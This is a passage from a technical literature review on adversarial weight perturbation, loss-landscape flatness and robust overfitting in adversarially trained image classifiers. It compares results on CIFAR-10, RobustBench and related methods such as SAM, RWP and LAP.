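These derivations don't settle how flatness and robustness relate in practice. Stutz and colleagues trained more than 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using many variants of adversarial training, and measured how much the robust loss (the cross-entropy on adversarial examples) rises when the weights move. Their average-case measure is the mean rise over ten random weight shifts, which move each layer by up to half the length of its weights. Their worst-case measure comes from a joint search for a weight shift and input changes that raise the loss, with the weight shift held to a far smaller radius. The main text gives this radius as 0.00075 of each layer's length and the supplement as 0.003, apparently for the same results.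 For both measures, they run new attacks on the shifted network and subtract the loss at the original weights. Low values mean a flat landscape, so "sharpness" is a clearer name for both measures.

Average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test pictures, while worst-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.54. The lower correlation fits poorly with the explanation of AWP, which trains against worst-case shifts. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure depends more on the chosen radius and is harder to compare across methods. It is also noisy, since retraining the baseline changed it from 6.5 to 5.1. When average-case sharpness was measured on clean pictures instead of attacked ones, its correlation with the robust loss was only 0.27.

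The table shows some of the networks. Robust accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 test pictures that a network still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Label smoothing trains a network towards targets that give some probability to wrong classes, and Entropy-SGD is an optimizer designed to find flat regions.

| Training method | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
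|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| with AWP, γ = 0.001 | 1.44 | 13.82 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| with AWP, γ = 0.005 | 0.54 | 4.46 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| with AWP, γ = 0.01 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| with label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| with Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| with extra unlabelled pictures | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1 | 51.1 |

Label smoothing roughly halved the average-case sharpness but added only 1.6 points of robust accuracy at the last epoch. This is probably because it mostly made the network less confident in its wrong answers, which lowers the loss without correcting them. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The plain network's robust loss had climbed to 3.91 by the end of training, and label smoothing reduced it to 2.12. Stutz and colleagues found that reducing the loss has little effect on accuracy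 while the loss is above the guessing level, so part of the 0.85 correlation reflects confidence on pictures the network gets wrong anyway.

Entropy-SGD produced a slightly flatter network on average than training with extra unlabelled images, but its robust accuracy was almost ten points lower. With γ = 0.001, AWP produced a network that was sharper than the baseline on both measures, and about twice as sharp on the worst-case one. Its robust accuracy was still 4.1 points higher than the baseline's at the last epoch, although this was a single run and early stopping removed the advantage. The result suggests that AWP can reduce robust overfitting without making the final network flatter.

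Stutz and colleagues also tested eight published networks, which as a group were flatter and more robust than their own. The pattern did not hold within the group, because the most robust network, at 59.2%, had the highest average-case sharpness (0.70), while the flattest (0.08) reached 54.2%. The networks differ in architecture and training data, so this is weak evidence against a link between flatness and robustness, but it doesn't support using flatness to rank good models.

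### Three ways to misread flatness

Plots can give a misleading impression of flatness. The network trained with AWP looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones, even though its measured worst-case sharpness was less than half the baseline's. This is probably because the adversarial plots extended to 0.025 of each layer's length, well beyond both the radius within which sharpness was measured and the 0.01 shift that AWP used in training. A network can be fairly flat within the region where it was trained and steep outside it.

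Raw curvature can also mislead. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Stutz and colleagues doubled the weights of the baseline network's convolutional layers, which changes no prediction because the normalization after each layer cancels the scale. The eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505. Halving the original weights raised it to 7,936. Robust accuracy was 37.2% in all three cases. The eigenvalue changes by a factor of about four because, if doubling all of a function's inputs leaves its value the same, its second derivatives are a quarter as large at the doubled inputs. Their own flatness measures, which use shifts relative to the size of the weights, hardly changed.

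The third problem is inconsistent wording. Stutz and colleagues write in one place that AWP does not avoid robust overfitting, and in another that it avoids it altogether. Their supplement shows that both can be right. With γ = 0.01, the robust loss ended at 1.31, against 1.30 with early stopping, so there was practically no overfitting in the loss. Robust accuracy still fell, by 0.7 points under AutoAttack and by 1.8 under PGD-20. The AutoAttack drop is only seven images out of 1,000, but it matches the drop that Wu and colleagues found under PGD-20. With γ = 0.005, the robust loss rose from 1.36 to 1.57 and robust accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.0%. So AWP stops overfitting of the robust loss if the shift is large enough, and it reduces the decline in robust accuracy without quite eliminating it.

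### What SAM achieves without adversarial examples

SAM doesn't alter the images, so it directly tests whether weight flatness alone improves robustness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) use both theory and experiments to argue that it does in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*.

Their theory concerns a toy problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct label with probability p, and no small change can reverse its sign. Each of n other features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. These weak features are useful in combination, but an attacker who moves each of them by more than η turns them against the classifier. Let R be a linear classifier's weight on the robust feature divided by the sum of its weights on the others. Ordinary training gives

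R = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with a budget ε below η replaces η with η − ε, because the attack moves the mean of each weak feature towards zero. This multiplies R by η/(η − ε), so the classifier relies more on the robust feature. SAM with a small radius r multiplies R by about 1 + (2/3)r².

Both methods increase R, but by very different amounts. For η = 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, adversarial training doubles R, while SAM with a radius of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. According to the formula, SAM would need a radius of about 1.2 to double R, but the formula holds only for small radii. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to networks with many layers.

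In their experiments, SAM improved robustness considerably, but only against small attacks. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 32/255, or about 0.125. An ordinarily trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 94.5% clean accuracy and 31.7% robust accuracy. SAM with a radius of 0.4 reached 94.7% and 51.8%, and adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 reached 84.5% and 79.5%. SAM closed less than half of the robustness gap between ordinary and adversarial training, but it did so without lowering clean accuracy. The gain varied widely with the architecture. At a setting where SAM added 11.9 points of robust accuracy to this network, it added 2.4 points to a wider network and 2.9 to a vision transformer.

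The paper's most prominent comparison, a rise in robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, uses a baseline trained with the Adam optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which is closer to how the SAM networks were trained, gave 11.4%, so SAM's gain over it is 14.0 points. Even very mild adversarial training, with a budget of 1/255, reached a much higher robust accuracy of 58.6% on CIFAR-100, though its clean accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 78.7% for SAM.

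An L2 length of 0.125 is about a fourteenth of the longest change allowed by the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255. This length is close to the 0.14 from the linear calculation, although SAM's radius is an absolute length and the agreement may be a coincidence. The main experiments do not test SAM alone at 8/255. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, ten-step PGD cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with a radius of 0.4 from 94.7% to 56.4%, so little accuracy would probably remain at eight times that budget. SAM makes a network somewhat harder to fool, but based on these results it is not a replacement for adversarial training where robustness is the main aim.

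### Flat regions where the network is wrong

A more basic objection is that a network can be flat because it is confident, whether or not it is right. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, studied the sharpness of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. For a single picture, their measure is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²

Here w is the last layer's weights, pⱼ is the probability the network gives class j, and φ is the list of features fed into that layer. The formula doesn't include the correct label. With two classes at 50% each, the middle factor is 0.5. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02, which makes the loss about 25 times flatter, even if the network gave 99% to the wrong class.

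Walter and colleagues measured κ during ten-step PGD attacks on ordinarily trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it peaked around the third step, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. The peak marks the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Beyond it, the adversarial example lies in a flat region where the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

Adversarial training moved these flat regions further away. For networks trained at budgets above 5/255, an attack with a budget of 12/255 stayed in sharp regions, but an attack with a budget of 24/255 and 50 steps reached flat regions for most of the networks. By this measure, adversarial training made the networks sharper around the pictures, which seems to conflict with the findings of Stutz and colleagues. The conflict may come from how sharpness is measured, since robust networks tend to be less confident and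 lower confidence raises κ. Walter and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kanai and colleagues (2023), who concluded that smoothness in the input space leads to a weight landscape that is not flat.

The same group later worked out how much protection flatness can guarantee. Suppose the features change by at most L times the distance that the input moves, and φ has a length of at least r. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, first write the change in the features as a rotated and rescaled copy of φ. They then transfer the change to the last layer's weights, much as V did for the first layer above. A Taylor expansion around the weights gives, for any input change of length up to δ,

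rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

with k and m the dimensions of the last layer's weight matrix. Lower sharpness reduces the first term only. Even at κ = 0 the second remains, so the guaranteed radius has a ceiling. As an invented example, let r = L = 1, with 10 classes and 512 features. A rise in loss of up to 0.69 then allows a radius of about 0.15 at most, for inputs scaled to a length of 1 or less. If L is 10, the ceiling falls by a factor of 100. A flat last layer cannot make up for earlier layers that greatly amplify small changes.

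The bound also leaves out the first-order term of the expansion, on the assumption that the weights are at a minimum of the loss for each individual picture. Training brings the average gradient over all pictures close to zero, which is a weaker condition. The assumption is most plausible for pictures that the network classifies correctly with near certainty. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

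In their clearest experiment, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. In their model this multiplies every class score by the same number and, as in the linear example, leaves the decision boundary where it was. Larger factors made the network more confident and therefore much flatter, but did not change the input margin. They also made the loss rise far less under a weak attack, until it barely rose. At a factor of 50, the loss on one example picture stayed nearly constant along the attack's path until a point where it rose sharply.

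This is why Walter and colleagues describe the protection as local. For a given network, they found that pictures with lower sharpness had wider flat basins around them. Flatness limits how fast the loss rises near a picture, but the basin may still end within the perturbation budget, and an attacker who changes the inputs has no reason to stay inside it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts this distinction but argues that local flatness is enough for fine-tuning, where the weights tend to stay near their starting point.

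### Sharper networks that are more robust

In one comparison of methods for training across several machines, the flatter network was less robust. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares centralized training, in which all machines update one shared network, with decentralized training, in which each machine keeps its own copy and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies. The copies differ slightly, which helps them leave narrow valleys in the loss. Cao and colleagues prove that, for large batches and small perturbation budgets, decentralized training escapes local minima faster and so favours flatter ones. The proof treats the curvature around a minimum as constant, equal to its value at the minimum.

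Their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet agreed with this at small budgets. At larger budgets, the decentralized networks were sometimes sharper than the centralized ones, but with large batches they still had higher clean and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to optimization, because centralized training with large batches lowered the training loss less under strong attacks. As with the early-stopped network in Wu and colleagues' comparison, a flat landscape did not make up for a poorer fit to the training images.

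## Do the gains of weight perturbation hold against strong attacks?

Most of AWP's gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains under AutoAttack. AWP adds between 1.4 and 3.1 points with four of the five training methods Wu and colleagues tested, but only 0.5 with the fifth, which trains on half a million extra images. Part of the gain over TRADES probably comes from better training settings. Averaging the weights over the course of training also brings gains of similar size, with almost no extra computation.

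### AutoAttack results with and without AWP

The main test in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* adds AWP to five methods on wide networks: plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART, pre-training and RST (robust self-training). MART resembles TRADES but gives its KL term more weight on pictures where the network assigns the true class a low probability. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on a larger image collection and fine-tunes it for 50 epochs. RST uses an ordinary classifier to label extra pictures, then applies TRADES to both these and the original training pictures. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points.

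| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 | 2.94 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 3.13 | 2.12 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 0.52 | 1.13 |

The average gain from weight perturbation is 2.5 points under PGD-20 and 2.1 under AutoAttack, or about 87% as large. The AutoAttack gain is 71% of the PGD-20 gain for plain adversarial training, 61% for pre-training and 46% for RST, while TRADES and MART gain more under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

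MART shows how misleading PGD-20 can be. Without AWP, MART beats TRADES by 2.2 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 2.0 under AutoAttack. AWP does not cause this reversal, since MART loses 7.5 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack without AWP and 6.5 with it.

The other attacks that Wu and colleagues ran also give no sign of gradient masking. TRADES with AWP keeps 63.49% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 59.27% under PGD with 20 steps, 59.12% under PGD with 100 steps, and 63.85% under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone. More steps and true gradients make the attack stronger, as expected when the gradients are informative. With RST, AWP lowers accuracy under the one-step attack from 69.60% to 67.94% but raises it under all the stronger ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern with masking.

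### Checkpoints and borrowed baselines

For each method and each attack, Wu and colleagues reported the highest accuracy that any checkpoint reached on the test images. This probably inflates the results by a few tenths of a point (Rice and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 points in their comparison). Most of the inflation cancels out if both sides of a comparison use the same rule.

The effect of choosing among checkpoints does not cancel for three of the AutoAttack baselines. Wu and colleagues took the figures for TRADES, pre-training and RST from a public leaderboard that lists one finished network per entry, so only the networks with AWP had several checkpoints to choose from. Two of these rows also seem to mix different networks. The TRADES row lists a clean accuracy of 84.65%, but the network with the 53.08% AutoAttack score has a clean accuracy of 84.92% on RobustBench. The pre-training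 row lists 87.89%, compared with 87.11% on RobustBench. In these two rows, the PGD-20 and AutoAttack gains are apparently measured from different baseline networks, so the share of the PGD-20 gain that remains under AutoAttack is only approximate.

A difference of a few tenths of a point hardly matters for a gain of two or three points, but it does for RST's gain of 0.52. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports a variation of about 0.25 points for adversarial training with extra pictures. If two networks each vary by that much independently, the difference between them varies by about 0.35 points. Chance and the choice of checkpoint could therefore explain much of RST's gain, which also came with a 1.4-point loss in clean accuracy.

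Gowal and colleagues got larger effects from small changes in how they handled the extra pictures. Using a different classifier to select and label half a million of them added 0.71 points, and raising their share of each batch from 50% to 70% added 0.95.

### Weight decay

AutoAttack guards against a badly tuned attack, but a comparison can also mislead if one network had better training settings. The most important of these settings here is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found three values in common use (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005). They trained a WideResNet-34-10, the network Wu and colleagues used for plain adversarial training, with each value. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43% with the smallest value and 52.19% with the largest. That difference of 5.8 points is more than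 AWP added to any of the five methods. Clean accuracy hardly changed (85.87% and 86.07%), so ordinary test results would not have revealed the problem.

Wu and colleagues used the largest weight decay value for plain adversarial training, and their baseline of 52.60% is slightly better than the 52.19% of Pang and colleagues. A poor choice of weight decay therefore does not explain the 1.44-point gain in that row. Pang and colleagues also tried label smoothing and a smoother activation function, but the best combination reached 53.01%, about a point below the result with AWP. Even a network twice as wide reached at most 53.66%.

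The TRADES comparison is less even because the original TRADES settings have a weight decay of 0.0002, while Wu and colleagues list 0.0005 for their own runs. When Pang and colleagues made only this change to TRADES, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.54% to 53.80%. Against that baseline, AWP's gain is 2.4 points instead of 3.1. Another of their TRADES runs, with a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255, reached 54.64%, which would leave a gain of 1.5 points. That budget is about 1% smaller, which makes the test slightly easier, but most of the difference between the two runs is probably chance. AWP's gain over a well-tuned TRADES network is therefore likely about two points.

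### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging is a cheaper way to look for flat regions. It keeps a second copy of the network, θ′, and after every training step moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

τ is just below 1, for example 0.995. Training continues with θ as usual, and people use the network θ′ afterwards. The method needs extra memory for the second copy but no extra gradients, while AWP needs one more backward pass per batch.

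Gowal and colleagues found that averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra images and by 0.73 points with them, measured with AutoAttack and one additional attack. The corresponding gains from AWP are similar, at 1.44 points for plain adversarial training and 0.52 for RST. The similarity is only suggestive, because Gowal and colleagues started from baselines of 50.80% and 58.41%, about one to two points lower than those in the table above.

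Averaging may also work partly for the same reason as AWP. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that averaging flattens the adversarial loss landscape and therefore reduces the robust generalization gap. But averaging does not prevent robust overfitting, because older weights gradually lose their influence on the average. With τ = 0.9975, the weights from 400 steps earlier count about 37% as much as the current ones. In batches of 128 images, 400 steps are roughly one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data. After many epochs of overfitting, the average therefore consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

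Weight averaging also changes the comparison between AWP and data augmentation. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that earlier attempts at augmentation failed, including those of Wu and colleagues, but reports that augmentation significantly improves robustness when combined with weight averaging. AWP's advantage over cutout and mixup therefore applies to those methods used without weight averaging.

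### A comparison under one set-up

Some reruns of AWP repeat the original training conditions. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, for example, keeps the original 200 epochs, learning rate and weight decay. Stutz and colleagues instead trained for 150 epochs with a lower learning rate, and they tested weight averaging and weight decay in the same set-up as AWP. They used 500 test pictures to choose when to stop training and a separate 1,000 for their AutoAttack test, which avoids the checkpoint problem.

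For each method, the table shows the setting that did best with early stopping. AutoAugment alters the training images using rules found by an automated search. A cyclic learning rate repeatedly rises and falls during training. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Clean accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.4 | 37.2 | 79.8 |
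| with AWP, γ = 0.005 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 80.0 |
| with weight averaging, τ = 0.9975 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 80.4 |
| with weight decay of 0.005 | 45.7 | 40.6 | 81.2 |
| with AutoAugment | 46.5 | 46.0 | 83.1 |
| with a cyclic learning rate | 46.4 | 46.4 | 80.3 |

With early stopping, AWP gains 1.3 points over plain adversarial training, close to the 1.44 points that Wu and colleagues found with a larger network. But 1.3 points is 13 pictures out of 1,000, and weight averaging leads AWP by three pictures, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. The three other values of τ gave between 42.0% and 45.8%, with no steady trend, so results seem to vary more between runs than between methods. Choosing the best of several settings on the same 1,000 pictures also favours methods with more settings to choose from.

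The results differ much more at the last epoch. AWP was 7.8 points ahead of plain adversarial training and 5.0 ahead of weight averaging, which overfitted badly, as expected from the argument about forgetting. Stronger weight decay helped less than AWP. AutoAugment and the cyclic learning rate did at least as well as AWP, and AutoAugment had about three points more clean accuracy. AWP is therefore one of several effective remedies for robust overfitting.

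Stutz and colleagues also tested the published network that combines TRADES with AWP. It classified 56.1% of the 1,000 test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, close to the 56.17% that Wu and colleagues reported for the full test set. Its robust accuracy on training pictures was 83.5%. The published TRADES network without AWP had a robust accuracy of 53.6% on test pictures and 66.4% on training pictures, so the robust generalization gap was 27 points with AWP and 13 without it.

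This is surprising, because the stated purpose of AWP is to narrow that gap. The network with AWP did better on test pictures because it fitted the training pictures better, by enough to outweigh the wider gap. Training length may explain part of this, since the original TRADES settings stop training after 76 epochs, while Wu and colleagues trained for up to 200. The result fits the view that AWP helps by making longer training useful.

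### Standing on RobustBench in April 2026

When Wu and colleagues published their results in 2020, AWP led the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without extra data. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked RST with AWP 33rd, with a robust accuracy of 60.04%, and TRADES with AWP 56th, with 56.17%. The leading network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is far larger and was trained with 300 million images produced by a generative model.

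Most of the progress since 2020 seems to come from data and network size. Six entries that use the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture as TRADES with AWP, and no extra or synthetic images, rank above it, but the best reaches 58.04%, only 1.9 points more. The difference is much larger when methods can use more data. The best WideResNet-28-10 entry, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 67.73%, 7.7 points more than RST with AWP, which uses the same architecture.

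RobustBench ranks its entries by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. The network that Bunzel's review puts first has an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks it second because a tailored attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. AutoAttack can overstate robustness when a network contains added components that interfere with gradients or otherwise make adversarial examples harder to find. This is not a particular concern for AWP, which changes only the training and adds no components to the network. RobustBench does not flag either AWP result as potentially unreliable, and no known attack has reduced either network's accuracy below its AutoAttack score.

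### AWP in later systems

At least one later entry builds directly on AWP. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) starts from TRADES with AWP and adds a new way of augmenting the training images. On a WideResNet-34-10 it reaches 57.81% robust accuracy and 88.71% clean accuracy, against 56.17% and 85.36% for TRADES with AWP alone. The difference is a rough measure of what the additions contribute, but measuring AWP's own contribution would require retraining the full system without it. The short notes on RobustBench mention synthetic images and ensembles but do not list every part of a training method, so we cannot tell from the rankings how many of the leading systems use AWP.

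The first large improvement after AWP came from Gowal and colleagues, who combined TRADES with weight averaging, a different activation function and larger networks, without using AWP. With extra images, their method scored 62.80% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, 2.8 points more than RST with AWP on the same architecture. Without extra images, it reached 56.86% on a WideResNet-34-20, slightly more than TRADES with AWP on a network half as wide.

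There is some reason to expect AWP to help little with millions of synthetic pictures, though this is uncertain. A large supply of training pictures reduces robust overfitting, as AWP does. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, the network with extra unlabelled pictures lost no robust accuracy after its best checkpoint, so there was no overfitting for AWP to correct. This would explain why AWP gained so little with RST. It also fits the larger gain with pre-training, because the extra pictures come only at the start, so the network can still overfit to CIFAR-10 during fine-tuning. But RST used half a million extra pictures and the current leader used 600 times as many, so any prediction for such networks extrapolates far from one small result.

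## What other ways of perturbing weights have been tried?

AWP uses the whole batch to search for one worst-case weight shift, with the same relative size limit for every layer. Later methods compute the shift from selected images, treat the weights as random variables, or shift some layers more than others. Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP), which selects images by their loss, has the best evidence of an improvement over AWP on CIFAR-10. Researchers have also perturbed weights for other purposes, such as preventing a sudden collapse in robustness during fast adversarial training or keeping a network accurate when its weights change.

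### Shifts computed from low-loss pictures

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (RWP) tested which adversarial examples AWP needs to compute its weight shift. The researchers trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed the shift only from examples whose loss lay in a chosen range. Low-loss examples alone were enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using only high-loss examples failed to stop it and lowered robust accuracy. The researchers concluded that the shift has to keep the network from memorizing low-loss examples.

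These easy examples have relatively little influence on AWP's weight shift. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. An adversarial example with a loss of 0.3 has p ≈ 0.74, and one with a loss of 3.0 has p ≈ 0.05. If their true-class scores are equally sensitive to the weights, the second example contributes almost four times as much to the shift as the first.

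RWP leaves the high-loss examples out of the calculation. Apart from a constant factor, each step on the weights is

v ← v + ∇ᵥ Σ 1[ℓᵢ ≤ c] · ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on adversarial example i at the shifted weights, and 1[ℓᵢ ≤ c] is 1 if that loss is at most the threshold c and 0 otherwise. After each step, RWP rescales v to length γ‖w‖. It takes up to ten steps and stops sooner if every example in the batch has a loss above c.

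On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, or a true-class probability of about 0.18, so the network still gets many of the "low-loss" examples wrong. Because of the rescaling, a single example below the threshold is enough to produce a full-length shift, so the threshold mostly affects its direction.

Robust accuracy improved with more steps, up to about seven, whereas AWP gained almost nothing from extra steps. Running all ten steps takes 21 backward passes per batch, compared with 12 for AWP, although stopping early avoids some of them.

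With a PreAct ResNet-18, RWP raised the best PGD-20 accuracy from AWP's 55.5% to 58.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.5% to 61.2% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 31.2%, a gain hardly larger than the reported spread of about 0.2 points for each method.

### Weights as random variables

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding plain random noise to the weights did little for adversarial training. Parametric Noise Injection (2019) learns how strong the noise should be. It replaces a weight w with w + α·η, where η is random noise, and gradient descent adjusts α along with the weights. If the noise stays on at test time, a fair attack has to average its gradients over several draws of the noise, because a single noisy gradient can point the attack in the wrong direction. The method's original experiments don't compare it with AWP, which appeared a year later.

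Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, looked at how the weights vary together. PAC-Bayes arguments like the one for AWP usually assume that the noise in each weight is independent, but correlations can change the effect of the noise considerably. For example, if a score is w₁ + w₂ and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the score's standard deviation is about 0.14 if the weights vary independently, but 0.19 if their correlation is 0.8.

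Jin and colleagues derived a bound that allows for such correlations. Their method, S²O (second-order statistics optimization), adjusts the correlations during training to tighten the bound. It doesn't search for a worst-case shift, so it can be combined with AWP, and they report that the combination improves on AWP alone.

*S²O* (2026), a later version of this work, estimates the correlations with a Laplace approximation, which treats the loss near the current weights as a quadratic bowl and infers the spread of the weights from its curvature. On a PreAct ResNet-18, S²O raised accuracy under PGD from 52.8% to 55.1% on CIFAR-10, from 28.0% to 30.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.9% to 64.8% on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the 55.4% Wu and colleagues reached with AWP on the same architecture. S²O also raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points on all three datasets, but it increased training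 time by 19% on CIFAR-10.

### Catastrophic overfitting and layer-aware perturbation

Adversarial training is much faster with a single-step attack. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, measured 11.0 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 for single-step training and 59.1 seconds for ten-step PGD training. But single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on, whereas in robust overfitting, robustness declines gradually over many epochs.

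The risk of collapse grows with the perturbation budget. R-FGSM, a common single-step method, starts its attack from a random point. In Lin's tests, it reached 46.0% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, but 0% at 12/255. In one run at 16/255, the collapse took only 18 training steps.

Lin looked for the layers where this collapse begins by adding random shifts to the weights of one layer at a time and measuring the change in loss. When the network was most robust, the early layers were less sensitive to these shifts than the late ones. During the collapse, the early layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most sensitive. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

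Lin attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", large weights in the early layers that defeat the single-step attack without providing real robustness. To test this, he removed weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under the single-step attack by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. This supports the link between the early layers and the false robustness, but the network recovered very little real robustness, since 2.65% is well below the 10% expected from guessing.

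Layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), which first appeared in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), is meant to disrupt these shortcuts. In a network with L layers, it shifts layer l by a relative amount

λ_l = β · (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^p)

where β sets the overall size and p controls how quickly the shift shrinks with depth. With L = 17 and p = 1, for example, the first layer gets the full β, the fifth 0.44β, the ninth 0.24β and the last 0.02β.

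LAP takes the gradient for its weight shift from the same backward pass that produces the single-step attack on the pictures, so it needs no extra pass. The gradient therefore comes from the pictures before the attack alters them, while AWP uses the adversarial examples. LAP also leaves the shifts in place after each update so that they accumulate, whereas AWP removes them.

Lin reports that LAP prevents catastrophic overfitting and improves robustness. His thesis also presents a remedy that doesn't perturb weights, which penalizes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack accidentally lowers the loss. At a budget of 16/255, R-FGSM alone fell to 0% robust accuracy. With the penalty it reached 23.9%, and training took only 1.8% longer.

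### Catastrophic overfitting as weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, attributes the same collapse to the overall path of the weights during training. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack and a perturbation budget of 8/255, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout.

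Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1

With a new single-step attack run at each point, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path. For weights saved after the collapse, the same path removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Because the loss changes so little, training with the single-step attack does almost nothing to move the weights back. The images that lost robustness first tended to have had the smallest logit margins before the collapse.

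Lin's sharp landscape and Pan's flat path are compatible because Lin moved the weights in random directions, while Pan followed the one direction that training had taken. They differ more on where the change happens. Lin points to the early layers, but Pan does not single out any layer. Measuring how much of Pan's drift lies in the early layers would show whether both describe the same change.

Pan's measurements also suggest that LAP may work by partly reversing the changes in the weights that occur during the collapse. Clean accuracy rises during the collapse, while LAP shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on clean pictures. Neither Lin nor Pan tested this idea.

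Pan's own remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on validation pictures falls more than eight points below its best value. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, and at the start of a collapse it fell by at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the running average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

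Pan combined the reset with a training loss that keeps the scores for clean and altered pictures close together. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.20. The best earlier single-step method in his comparison, which did not include LAP, reached 50.10%. Multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

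Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four did with it, but Pan notes that this result is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53% with the reset. The method also did best among the single-step methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but no reset took place in those runs, so the gains there come from the training loss. Resetting fails with plain single-step training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

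### Fine-tuning vision-language models

CLIP matches images with text and can classify pictures without training on the specific classes. Fine-tuning it on one dataset can improve accuracy on that dataset but reduce accuracy on other kinds of pictures, and adversarial fine-tuning often makes this drop larger. *The Geometry of Robustness* presents GRACE, a method that combines weight perturbation with two other ways of limiting the drop.

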